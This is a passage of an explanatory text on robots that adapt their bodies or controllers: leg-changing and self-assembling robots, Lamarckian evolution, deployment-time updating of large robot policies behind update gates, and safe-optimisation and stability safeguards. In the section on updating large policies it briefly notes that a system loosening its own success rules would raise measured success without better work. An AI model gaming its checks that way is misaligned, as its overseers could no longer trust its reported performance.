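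For each combination, the program fitted a formula that predicts the cost from the roughness r and hardness h of the ground:

predicted COT = a₀ + a₁r + a₂h + a₃r² + a₄rh + a₅h²

A depth camera measured roughness and force sensors in the front feet measured hardness. Outdoors, the robot then repeated these steps:

```
repeat while walking:

    take three steps with each leg
    measure roughness, hardness and COT
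    add the measurements to the formula for these leg lengths

    predict COT for neighbouring leg lengths
    if the best prediction is lower than the COT just measured:
        change to those leg lengths while walking
```

The robot considered only neighbouring combinations, which differ by at most 12.5 mm in the upper leg and 20 mm in the lower leg. This kept each change short, but the robot could miss a better combination further away.

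An indoor test on two surfaces showed why one leg length may not be enough. The table gives the average cost of transport for two fixed settings.

| Leg setting | On concrete | On gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Best for concrete | 23 | 37 |
| Best for gravel | 36 | 26 |

When the robot detected the edge of the gravel, it stopped, changed its legs and continued, which kept its cost low on both surfaces.

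The outdoor course went from grass to a concrete road and back to grass, with 32 measurements on each section. The model's first predictions were wrong by about 25, as large as a typical cost. The grass was rougher than the gravel and harder than the concrete in the model's training data, so the model had to predict beyond that data. After 16 measurements the error was below 6.

On the first stretch of grass, the median cost of transport was 22 with changing legs and 27 with the fixed legs that had done best overall indoors. The researchers report reductions of about 17% there, 10% on the road and 26% on the second stretch of grass. A 5 kg robot with a battery holding about 200 kilojoules could walk about 185 metres at a cost of transport of 22, compared with 151 metres at 27, if walking used all the battery's energy.

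The real saving would be smaller, because the energy figure covered only the joint motors, not the motors that changed the legs, and the robot took no measurements during a change. The fixed legs were also a fairly weak comparison, because the researchers had chosen them for sand, gravel and concrete instead of grass. On the second stretch of grass, the robot used leg lengths similar to those it had used on the road. A single setting in that range might have done nearly as well on both surfaces. If so, much of the benefit came from finding good legs for the site, not from changing them at each new surface. The indoor test is better evidence that changing back and forth can help.

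### Robots that join into larger ones

Small robots can also change shape by connecting to one another. A chain of them might cross a gap that would stop a single robot, then separate to pass through a narrow opening. Two European projects, SYMBRION and REPLICATOR, planned robots that would join into larger "organisms" and evolve.

The hardware progressed further than the evolution. Eiben and colleagues list SYMBRION among several projects that were developing robots with reconfigurable, modular bodies. Winfield describes its larger aim as "smart matter" that would mate and replicate over many generations, and says it had only limited success. If he was right that all evolved physical bodies had been evolved in simulation, no organism made of joined robots had evolved its shape in the real world by 2015.

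Eiben and colleagues point out that robots with a store of modules can assemble a working copy of an organism, but they can't manufacture the motors, gears and electronics inside each module. With 60 modules and six per organism, a population could not exceed ten, and a new organism could form only if one of the ten came apart.

*Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system with simpler modules, called Truss Links. Each is a bar that extends from 28 to 43 cm and has a magnetic connector at each end. On a sloping course, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a flat shape. The flat shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

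The extra link made the robot 66.5% faster down a 10° slope, at about 3 mm per second. Each step took 16 seconds instead of 36, although steps were shorter on average and their length varied far more. Links are programmed to detach when their batteries run low, and in another test the robot dropped its walking stick and picked up a replacement.

Columbia Engineering says the process lets machines absorb and reuse parts, and quotes Wyder saying that "true autonomy" requires robots to sustain themselves physically. The experiments demonstrate the physical part of this, but a person controlled the links by keyboard in every experiment, and nothing evolved. Forming the first tetrahedron took 37 attempts, during which the researchers adjusted the course and the operator learned to control the robot. In a later test, one robot lifted other links into a tetrahedron in three of the last ten attempts,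 after many earlier trials to find a suitable set-up.

Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat six-link shape formed in 44.3% of them, partly because the links started close together, but the tetrahedron never formed. The researchers argue that it would have formed eventually, since the operator had managed to make it. That may be true, but with no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance per run is probably below 0.15% and could be much lower. A robot will need sensors and a controller to find and attach its own parts.

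### A new robot from two parents

Evolution could produce a new robot instead of altering an existing one. *Learning Locomotion Skills in Evolvable Robots* (Lan, van Hooft and colleagues, 2020) uses a model called the Triangle of Life, which divides a robot's life into three stages. The first begins at conception, when a program combines the genomes of two parents, and ends when the new body is complete. In infancy, the robot learns to control that body. In maturity, it does its work and can become a parent, which starts the cycle again.

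Infancy is necessary because recombination can give a child a controller that doesn't suit its body. Parents have usually shown that their bodies and controllers work together, but a child's combination is new. Suppose one parent walks on four short legs and the other crawls on two long ones. Their child might have three legs of different lengths and a controller meant for four. It might even have more sensors than its controller has inputs.

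Lan and colleagues tested a learning method on three modular robots: a "spider", a "gecko" and their offspring. Each joint had an oscillator that produced rhythmic movement, and learning set how the oscillators affected one another. To turn left, the robot reduced the force of the joints on its left side. The program needed to know only where each joint was, so the method could work for many body shapes.

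The robots learned in simulation, over 1,500 trials of 60 seconds each. This took about an hour on a 32-core computer, whereas the same trials on a physical robot would take 25 hours of walking, plus time for repositioning, charging and repairs. The researchers then transferred the controllers to the physical robots. All three could approach a fixed target and follow a moving one, although the offspring had some difficulty turning right because of its long right limb.

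The offspring came from an earlier project in the same laboratory. Nygaard and colleagues classify the project's 2017 proof of concept, by Milan Jelisavcic and others, as manual assembly. The physical robots show that a child can have two robot parents, but people still had to assemble the child.

### Passing on what a parent learned

A new robot that has to learn to use its body could save time by inheriting what its parents learned. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. The simulated cleaning robots in the epigenetic programming experiments used it, but their bodies did not evolve.

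Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Lamarck's Revenge*, tested it in simulation on modular robots whose bodies and controllers both evolved. The task was to visit two target points in order within 40 seconds. Each new robot went through the following steps:

```
body  = mutated mix of two parents' body genomes
brain = mutated copy of the fitter parent's brain genome

build the body and read its joint weights from brain
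improve those weights over 280 trials
fitness = score with the improved weights

if inheritance is Lamarckian:
    write the improved weights back into brain
```

The last step is difficult when parents and children have different joints. Luo and colleagues solved this by giving every possible joint position its own place in the genome. The robots had at most ten modules, so a joint could be in any of 440 positions around the central module. With 14 weights per position, the genome held 6,160 numbers, most of which a given robot didn't use. If a child had a leg in the same place as its parent, it inherited the weights the parent had improved for that leg. A leg in a new place used weights that the parent had carried but never tried.

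In the comparison group, robots learned in the same way but passed on the brain genome they had at birth. Their children still inherited a controller that had evolved over many generations, so the experiment doesn't measure the advantage over starting with random weights. That advantage could be larger.

The experiment ran each version 20 times, with 30 generations and 775 robots per run. By the end, average fitness was about 25% higher with Lamarckian inheritance. The Lamarckian version reached the comparison group's final level in about half the generations, saving 16 generations of 25 robots, or 112,000 learning trials, per run. At 40 seconds per trial, that is about 52 days of walking for one robot. The Lamarckian children also scored higher before they had learned anything themselves. This advantage was greatest for children that closely resembled their parents, as expected if learned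 weights suit a particular body.

The variety of bodies also fell faster under Lamarckian inheritance. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that evolution was finding good bodies sooner, but less variety would leave fewer alternatives if conditions changed, which they never did in the simulated arena. They acknowledge that in a changing environment, offspring might inherit learned behaviour that no longer works, and that the method still needs testing on physical robots.

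### What a new shape adds and what it costs

Robots at the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant had to squeeze through a narrow duct, cross gaps between platforms and climb over debris. A controller cannot make a rigid frame narrower or a fixed leg longer, so the operators had to use many specialised robots, which meant more deployments and longer missions. A robot that could change shape might do several of their jobs. With its legs at their longest, the outdoor version of DyRET stands about 13 cm taller than with them at their shortest, and its feet can reach a volume about 75% larger. Only 11% of the space its feet can reach at the shortest setting is also within reach at the longest, so a robot with fixed legs could not copy both ways of walking by changing its gait.

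This flexibility makes DyRET heavier and slower to adapt. Each leg weighs about as much as the central body, so the robot has to lean away from a leg before lifting it. Going from the shortest legs to the longest tested outdoors takes four changes of up to 20 seconds each, with 15 seconds of measurement between them. The sequence lasts about two minutes, during which the robot walks about 4 metres. If the ground changes every few metres, the legs will often still be set for the previous surface.

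Modules avoid some of this delay when a spare is within reach, but someone has to supply them. The materials for a Truss Link cost more than $200, so those for a seven-link robot cost over $1,400. A new body also needs time to learn. In Luo and colleagues' scheme, a physical robot would need 280 trials of 40 seconds, or about three hours of walking, before it was ready to work, not counting the time to assemble it, recharge it or return it to the start.

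## Improving large robot policies and their code from deployment experience

The controllers described so far are small. The Khepera's controller has eighteen weights, and the largest genome in Luo and colleagues' experiment held 6,160 numbers. Many current robot arms instead run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network with billions of weights. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the red block", and outputs a short sequence of arm and gripper movements. Roboticists call such a trained network a policy.

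Engineers adjust the billions of weights in a large robot policy by fine-tuning, which means training the network further on new examples. For each example, the training program calculates which way to move every weight to bring the network's output closer to the recorded action. Random mutation is a poor way to adjust so many weights because each trial yields only one score.

A VLA often works under an orchestrator, a program built around a language model. The orchestrator splits a task into steps and assigns each one to the VLA or to a scripted routine, such as moving the gripper to a set position. After deployment, such a robot can change the VLA's weights, the code around it, the orchestrator's stored skills and notes, or the rules that judge whether an attempt succeeded. Changes to these rules need the most care, because a looser rule raises the measured success rate without improving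 the robot's work.

Any of these changes can make the robot perform worse. An update gate is a test that a proposed change must pass before the robot adopts it. If the change fails, the robot returns to the old version.

### How ROBO-COP decides on an update

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, describe ROBO-COP, which changes both the VLA's weights and the orchestrator's notes while the robot attempts its assigned task:

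```
policy   = pretrained VLA
notes    = empty
examples = empty

repeat while the robot is working:

    attempt the task, using policy, scripted routines and notes
    add lessons from the attempt to notes
    add each skill that worked to examples

    if the controller decides to train:
        candidate = pretrained VLA, fine-tuned on all examples
        try candidate during the next 25 attempts
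        if it passes every check:
            policy = candidate
        if it had enough tries to be judged:
            mark advice against using the VLA as unverified
```

Many attempts in an unfamiliar setting fail, so the program collects training examples skill by skill. If the robot picks up a cup and then drops it in the wrong bin, the pickup can still become an example. One language model reads the code and its output, names each skill and judges whether it worked. Another checks six frames of video. In one case it rejected a grasp that had looked successful from the text, because the gripper had closed on nothing. The program also collects scripted movements, so the VLA can learn from routines it did not perform.

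The controller is also a language model. It can trigger training only after at least 30 attempts have produced usable examples, and at most three times per task. Based on recent failures, it either waits or names up to four skills that the new policy should improve.

During the trial period, the robot tries the candidate first on those skills and falls back on the old policy or a script if the candidate fails. This protects the robot's work better than (1+1)-ONLINE does, where an untried controller has the robot to itself for the whole trial. But it also means that the robot can complete a task despite a bad candidate, so the program needs more than the overall success rate. It applies two numerical checks:

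success rate during the trial period ≥ b − 0.1

candidate's rate for skill s ≥ old policy's rate for skill s − 0.1

where b is the recent success rate with the old policy, and s is any skill that an earlier update was meant to improve, provided the candidate has attempted it often enough. A language model then reviews what the candidate achieved on its target skills and can veto it. If the program can't interpret the review, that counts as a veto. No person has to approve the change.

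Twenty-five attempts are a small sample. Suppose b is 0.6, so the robot must succeed in at least 13 of 25 attempts. If an update has lowered the true success rate to 0.4, the robot will still pass about 15% of the time. With ten attempts, as in the physical tests, it would pass about 37% of the time. The skill checks and the review should catch some of these bad updates, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the judges make mistakes.

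After an update, the notes still describe the old policy. If they record that the VLA can't grasp a red block, the orchestrator will keep using a script even if the new policy can grasp it. ROBO-COP therefore keeps such advice but marks it as unverified. It does the same after rejecting a candidate policy, because the candidate's failures would otherwise count against the policy that replaced it.

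### Nine points in simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested ROBO-COP on ten simulated tasks, such as sorting blocks and clearing cups into bins. Each system made 100 attempts per task while learning. The researchers then froze it and tested it from 50 new starting arrangements. The table gives average success rates.

| System | While learning | In the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Same orchestrator, policy never changes | 68.7% | 64.8% |
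| Fine-tuning every 30 attempts, no verification | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| ROBO-COP | 73.2% | 73.8% |

ROBO-COP gained 9.0 points over the frozen policy, while scheduled fine-tuning gained only 1.0. The scheduled version lacked both the gate that verifies candidates and the controller that decides when to train, so the difference can't be attributed to the gate alone. ROBO-COP didn't train on three tasks where the robot already succeeded in at least 80% of attempts. Measuring what verification adds would require a version that keeps the controller but adopts every candidate.

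ROBO-COP's verification step rejected 5 of 12 candidate policies. Nobody tested those five after rejection, so the evidence that they were bad is indirect. Scheduled fine-tuning did worse than the frozen policy on three of the four tasks where ROBO-COP rejected its first candidate. This suggests updates were risky on those tasks, but scheduled fine-tuning produced different policies from the ones ROBO-COP rejected.

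Results also varied widely between tasks. ROBO-COP scored higher than the system with the frozen policy on five tasks and lower on five. Sorting blocks accounts for more than half of the total gain, because the frozen system fell from 61% during learning to 6% in the final test, when it was using its final notes. Without that task, the average gain is 4.0 points. On a can-stacking task, ROBO-COP rejected both of its candidates and kept the original weights, but still scored 30 points higher than the frozen system. The two systems' notes had developed differently, and the orchestrator's decisions vary from run to run. On three of the six tasks where ROBO-COP adopted an update, it scored 6 to 18 points lower than the frozen system. With only one learning run per task, it is hard to tell how much of any single difference comes from the new weights.

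A comparison with ASPIRE, a system that improves its programs but can't call a VLA, shows more clearly where the policy matters. On four tasks that scripted routines can complete, ASPIRE succeeded in 73.5% of tests and ROBO-COP in 72.0%. On three tasks that neither scripts nor the original VLA can complete alone, ASPIRE succeeded in 16.0% and ROBO-COP in 70.0%. The system with the frozen policy reached 53.3% on those three tasks, so most of that gap comes from being able to call a VLA at all.

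### Three tasks on a physical arm

The physical tests used 50 learning attempts and 20 final tests for each of three tasks, with time limits of 40 to 90 seconds.

| Task | What ROBO-COP did | Frozen policy | ROBO-COP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tape | Trained, then rejected the candidate | 40% | 40% |
| Lidded pot | Trained and adopted the candidate | 35% | 70% |
| Mustard and carrots | Did not train | 40% | 40% |

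The average rose from 38.3% to 50.0%, entirely because the robot succeeded with the lidded pot 14 times out of 20 instead of 7. If the two systems were equally good at this task, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

On the mustard and carrots task, Zhang and colleagues also ran the training that the controller had declined and deployed the resulting policy without verifying it. Success fell to 20%, half the rate of the unchanged policy. They take this as confirmation that the controller was right to wait. The result is a useful warning, but chance alone could easily produce the difference between 4 successes and 8.

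A person had to reset the objects between attempts, whereas the simulator did this automatically. A robot in a kitchen or warehouse would need someone to reset the objects or a task that resets itself. The robot also stopped working on a task while its candidate trained.

### New code around a fixed policy

In *Zetta ζ*, Ding, Mi and colleagues (2026) change the code around the VLA, specifically the critics (small programs that check for signs of failure), recovery routines and tools. The VLA's weights and the orchestrator's own logic stay fixed.

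Zetta has three loops that run at different speeds. The fastest runs during each attempt. If a critic detects that a plate has slipped from the gripper, for example, it might propose a recovery routine that grasps the plate again. The orchestrator decides whether to allow the recovery. The routine returns control to the VLA only when the problem is gone and the robot's contact with the object is steady.

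Another loop runs after a batch of attempts. Language-model agents group the failures by where they first departed from successful attempts, pick a typical failure from each group and look for its cause. They check the success criteria first, then the critics, the robot's estimate of where things are, its planning, its recovery routines and finally individual settings such as force limits. This order is meant to keep them from adjusting a setting to fix one failure when the fault lies elsewhere. An agent then writes a patch.

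The slowest loop determines whether the new code is kept. A patch must first succeed from the starting position of the failure it was written to fix. The agents then merge it with related patches, and the merged version must fix every failure in the group and raise the success rate from unseen starting positions. If a failure from these unseen positions leads to another change, the positions no longer count as unseen and the agents must choose new ones.

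Critics can only propose an intervention, the orchestrator approves it, and automated tests determine which code is kept. No person approves individual patches. The agents can question the success criteria, but an attempt counts as successful only if it passes the benchmark's own test, so they can't raise the final score by relaxing their own rules.

A single patch can make a sudden difference. In a task where the robot had to put a bottle in a bowl, the original VLA succeeded 10% of the time. Improving the gripper's approach raised this to 15%. The agents then found that the robot was losing the bottle on the way to the bowl. Adding a check that the grip was secure before the robot moved raised success to 95%.

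On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, average success rose from 73.6% to 93.6% over four rounds of changes. On LIBERO-Pro, which varies the instructions or object positions in familiar tasks, Ding and colleagues give a headline figure of 90.8%, which matches the average for the two easier groups of tests. Across all 40 combinations of task and variation, success rose from 32.0% to 71.1%. Four combinations stayed at zero, so critics and recovery routines could not compensate for everything the robot couldn't do.

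Routines written for moving objects to a stove also raised average success on three similar tasks from 64% to 84% without further changes. This is good evidence that the routines do more than correct for particular starting positions.

All of these results come from simulation, and the gate relies on that because a simulator can restart a failed attempt with every object exactly where it was, as many times as the agents need. On a physical robot, a person would have to put the objects back by hand, and small differences in their placement could decide whether a patch passed.

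### Fleets that share one policy

In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 two-armed AgiBot G1 robots, all using the same VLA, worked on eight tasks, including restocking shelves, making tea and packing shoes. A central computer first trained the VLA on earlier recordings, then continued training it for four hours while the robots worked and collected about 60 robot-hours of new data.

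The method is reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise. A tea-making attempt lasts several minutes, so this reward alone gives little information about which movements mattered. The program therefore trained another network, called a critic (unrelated to Zetta's critics), to estimate the chance of success from each situation. Training then favoured actions that raised the estimate. People could take over the controls when a robot went wrong, and training also used their corrections.

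The average score rose from 0.88 after training on recordings to 0.95 after the four hours. Most of the improvement was on the four long tasks, where the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Scores on the long tasks include partial credit, although the paper's summary calls all these figures success rates. Evaluators gave each step 1 point, half a point if it needed one retry or had a small flaw, or 0. A robot that completed five of six steps perfectly but failed to serve the tea would score 0.83.

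*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment with up to 96 AgiBot G2 robots. A separate policy for each of five tasks was trained first on human demonstrations and corrections, then only on the robots' own actions. The program took about three seconds of recording from shortly before each failure and searched successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the policy more often on what the robots had done at those moments. If a phone slipped as one robot lifted it, the policy would train more often on successful lifts by other robots.

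The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, compared with 75.0% for people controlling the robots remotely. Each policy had 120 tests on two robots that had supplied no training data, so the improvement did not depend on the quirks of the robots used for training.

The 96-robot run lasted most of a working day and took 660 robot-hours. The robots made 9,834 attempts and lost only 1.3% of their time to faults such as network failures or flat batteries. People no longer had to demonstrate the task, but they still had a lot of work, because the fleet made 24 attempts per minute and they had to label each one as a success or failure, reset the objects and watch for danger.

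Neither fleet used an update gate like ROBO-COP's. In Wang and colleagues' method, the robots receive the latest weights every 50 training steps, and the 96-robot system also sent out updates at regular intervals. The large runs ended well, but training with only eight robots made the policy worse than its starting point on two tasks. With 16 robots, the full method raised success at phone packing from 79.2% to 86.7%, but without the search for moments similar to failures, success fell to 64.2%.

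A fleet could use a more reliable gate than a single robot can. At 24 attempts per minute, 96 robots could test a candidate 120 times in well under 15 minutes. One group could also run the old policy while another ran the new one, so that both policies faced the same conditions. People would still have to judge and reset the attempts.

### Which of these systems evolve?

Ding and colleagues call Zetta "self-evolving", and Zhang and colleagues write that ROBO-COP's orchestrator and policy "co-evolve". One way to test such labels is to look for a population of competing versions, a source of variation, selection by performance, and inheritance from the surviving versions. A population of two is enough, since (1+1)-ONLINE has only a champion and a challenger.

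| What changes | Population | Variation | Selection | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBO-COP's policy | Current policy and one candidate | Fine-tuning | Update gate | Training examples, but not weights |
| Zetta's code | Current version and proposed patches | Edits by language models | Tests in a simulator | Each version builds on the last |
| The 16-robot fleet's policy | One shared policy | Reinforcement learning | None between policies | Each version continues from the last |
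| The 96-robot fleet's policies | One shared policy per task | Fine-tuning | Between recorded actions, not policies | Each version continues from the last |

The method in both papers is fine-tuning with a large supply of data, and neither paper presents it as evolution. Robots may briefly run different versions of a policy because updates reach them at different times, but those versions don't compete, so the fleets do not evolve in this sense.

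ROBO-COP comes closer, but its policies don't inherit from one another in the usual way. Every candidate starts from the original pretrained VLA, not from the policy that won the last comparison. A successful policy can affect its successors only through the examples it adds to the training set, and a rejected candidate may leave examples there too. ROBO-COP is therefore better described as repeated fine-tuning with an update gate. ROBO-COP would meet all four criteria if each candidate started from the current policy, though errors could then build up from one update to the next.

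Zetta's code meets all four. Its variation is deliberate, unlike random mutation, but selection and inheritance work in much the same way. Ding and colleagues compare the process to gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks, so evolution isn't the only reasonable description. The "self" in "self-evolving" is less accurate, because people supplied the VLA, the orchestrator, the simulator and the final test of success. Zetta developed its code in a simulator between batches of attempts and was then tested with that code fixed. This is offline evolution by the definitions used for the Khepera and Thymio robots, although the paper describes it as happening at deployment time.

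Robot time gives only a rough comparison between these methods and small evolved controllers. A Thymio robot evolved for one hour from random weights. ROBO-COP's 50 learning attempts with the lidded pot took at most 50 minutes, not counting resets and training. The 16-robot fleet used about seven and a half robot-hours per task, and the 96-robot run used 660 robot-hours on one task. But driving around a small arena is far easier than packing a phone, and the large policies had already learned from human demonstrations. None of these experiments gave both kinds of controller the same task, so we can't tell from these hours which method learns more from each trial.

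## Harm, instability and forgetting while a robot adapts

When a robot tests new controllers on itself, it has to run each one before it knows whether that controller is harmful. Suppose each trial has a 0.5% chance of damaging the robot or something nearby. If the trials are independent, the chance of at least one damaging event in 500 trials is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

or 92%. At the Thymio robots' rate of 120 trials an hour, a robot would reach 500 trials in just over four hours. To keep the overall chance below 5%, the risk per trial would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

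The actual risk varies from trial to trial. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) warns that a robot evolving on real hardware can damage itself or injure bystanders, especially in the early stages. Sharing the trials among a group, which Bredeche and colleagues recommend partly to reduce wear, lowers the risk to each robot but not to the group. If ten robots run 50 trials each, and each robot has a 22% chance of damage, the chance that at least one is damaged is 92%.

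A penalty for harmful behaviour can have an effect only after the first accident. In an example from *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019), a cleaning robot loses fitness for breaking a vase, but has to break one in training first. Experimenters build safeguards to suit each robot, such as the routine that freed stuck robots in Watson and colleagues' pen. They are unlikely to report broken robots, so the shortage of reported accidents is weak evidence that trials are safe. The 2019 paper suggests simulated benchmarks, such as mazes with deep holes or fragile objects, in which researchers could count accidents without damaging anything real.

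### Testing only what is probably safe

Intelligent Trial and Error, the method that helped the damaged six-legged robot, favours uncertain behaviours when it chooses what to test. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses the same kind of statistical model, a Gaussian process, but treats uncertainty as a reason for caution. It allows a trial of controller x only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ J

where μ(x) is the predicted performance, σ(x) is the uncertainty, J is the lowest performance that counts as safe, and β sets the level of caution. Here are two controllers with β = 2 and J = 0.5:

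| Controller | Prediction | Uncertainty | Cautious estimate | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.40 | No |

B looks better, but the robot can't test it yet. If trials of A and similar controllers reduce the uncertainty about B to 0.15 without changing the prediction for B, its cautious estimate rises to 0.60 and the robot may try it. In this way, the set of permitted controllers grows outwards from one the designer already knows is safe.

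*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) first applied SafeOpt, an algorithm of this kind, to controller tuning. SafeOpt started from a poorly performing controller on a physical quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, and improved it without human intervention. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several constraints, so a designer could, for example, set separate limits on tilt and speed.

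SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability and under several assumptions. The first controller must be safe, and measurement noise must stay within assumed limits. Performance must also vary as smoothly as the model assumes, because otherwise the model could miss a sudden drop between two tested controllers. The relation between a controller's settings and its performance must not change, which is hard to ensure for a robot that adapts because its body or surroundings are changing.

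*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) addresses the last assumption. In one test, the algorithm tuned the position controller of a small Crazyflie quadcopter as it flew figures of eight, and partway through the researchers changed the gains of the separate controller that holds the aircraft's attitude. When measurements depart too far from the model, the algorithm discards what it has learned and restarts from a fixed backup controller. However, it can detect a change only after the robot has flown with settings that may no longer be safe.

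The Crazyflie researchers used β = 2, a common choice. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a controller exactly at the limit has a 2.3% chance of performing below it. For 20 such controllers with independent errors, the chance that at least one performs below the limit is 37%. Most candidates are further inside the limit, and falling below it doesn't always cause a crash, but the risk can still add up over a long search.

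Safe optimisation would also be hard to combine with the evolutionary methods described earlier. The Crazyflie's position controller had four numbers to tune, whereas the Khepera's controller has eighteen. With more numbers, the robot has to test small steps in many more directions before it can move on. The large mutations that help (1+1)-ONLINE escape a local optimum would usually fail the safety test, because they produce controllers unlike any the robot has tried.

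A stored repertoire may be easier to make safe. *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) added safety constraints to Intelligent Trial and Error. A simulated damaged humanoid had to crawl as fast as possible with as few unsafe trials as possible. The new version ran fewer unsafe trials than the original and found faster safe ways to crawl, but did not guarantee that every trial would be safe.

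### Overriding individual commands

A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors, and changes any command that would take the robot out of a set of safe states. One kind uses a control barrier function h(x), which is positive when the robot's state x is inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is a positive constant. This allows h to fall quickly when the robot is far from the edge, but only slowly when it is close, and not at all once it gets there. If a command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that doesn't.

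For a robot driving straight at a wall, h can be the distance to the wall, d, minus a safety margin of 10 cm. Since d falls at the robot's speed v, the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 10)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 20 cm per second when it is 30 cm away and 5 cm per second when it is 15 cm away. It has to stop at 10 cm.

The filter suits evolution because its guarantee holds for any controller, even one built from a random genome. But the guarantee requires accurate sensor readings, a correct model of how the robot responds, and at least one safe command in every situation. If the robot in the example takes half a second to react, it will be 20 cm from the wall and still moving at 20 cm per second, twice the permitted speed. A worn motor or a longer leg could make a filter unreliable in the same way.

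A filter can also weaken selection against unsafe behavior. If it stops every robot that drives at a wall, a genome that keeps doing so may score nearly as well as one that turns away, and the group may come to depend on the filter. A designer could lower a genome's score each time the filter intervenes. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* suggests training models to block unsafe actions during embodied evolution, but presents this as a direction for research.

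### Switching between stable controllers

A robot can become unstable even if every controller it uses is stable. Imagine a robot that has to follow a line and has two errors to correct: x, its distance from the line, and y, the error in its heading. At each step, controllers A and B change the errors as follows:

A: new x = 2y, new y = 0
B: new x = 0, new y = 2x

The table shows x and y when both start at 1.

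| Step | A only | B only | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 |

Either controller alone removes both errors in two steps, although one error grows first. When the robot alternates between them, each controller takes over before the other has finished and doubles the remaining error. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, describe the general cause as a failure to absorb the energy that frequent switching adds.

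A minimum dwell time is the shortest time a robot must stay with one controller before it changes to another. In this example, two steps are enough to remove the errors before each switch. Lin and Antsaklis explain that a long enough dwell time always exists for a finite set of stable linear systems. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching only has to be slow on average. The number of switches in a time t must not exceed

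N₀ + t/τ

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for occasional bursts. If N₀ is 3 and τ is 60 seconds, the robot can switch up to 13 times in ten minutes.

The fixed-length trials in (1+1)-ONLINE are meant to make scoring fair, but they also impose a dwell time. They don't guarantee stability, because the dwell-time proof assumes that every controller is stable, and a new mutant may not be. Running an unstable controller for longer makes matters worse, so the robot also needs a way to end a dangerous trial early. Requiring only a minimum average dwell time allows a few of these early exits.

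Another approach is to find a common Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that falls under every controller. The robot can then switch controllers as often as needed and remain stable. Lin and Antsaklis give ways to check for such a function when each controller and the robot together form a linear system. The check is much harder for a neural network driving a robot among obstacles, especially if the program has to repeat it before every trial.

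Gradual adaptation can also become unstable, because it changes the system that produces the data it learns from. The Hebbian robot that got stuck near a wall was a mild example. A similar feedback loop in a crewed aircraft had far worse consequences.

### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96, which changed the gain, or how far the control surfaces moved to counter each degree per second of rotation. A high gain was useful in thin air, where the surfaces had little effect, but could cause violent movements in dense air.

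NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's adaptive controller, the MH-96, set its gain without measurements of the surrounding air. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation small. A large or rapid command could saturate the electronics and prevent the gain adjuster from detecting the oscillation, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. Once the surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed, the oscillation sustained itself. On two flights, the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

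On 15 November 1967, about a minute after launch, arcing in the motor of a wing-mounted experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but NASA's biography of the pilot, *Michael J. Adams*, says he still had a good chance of recovering and landing. Then the MH-96 began to oscillate and did not reduce the gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

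According to the biography, the accident board attributed the heading error to distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo, and the break-up to the adaptive control system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a later review by Barshi, Statler and Orr, puts more emphasis on management and equipment. It concludes that arcing in equipment not qualified for the flight started the accident, and that neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems and false data. It found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

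The reviewers agree with the board that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, along with a design that let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control. According to NASA's sources, then, the adaptive system was responsible for the break-up but did not start the accident.

Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, about a minute and a half before it began. He was supposed to do this, but the reviewers believe he forgot while his workload was extremely high. A robot should therefore return to fixed settings automatically where possible. For example, the program could stop adapting whenever a motor reaches its limit, because the data may then be misleading.

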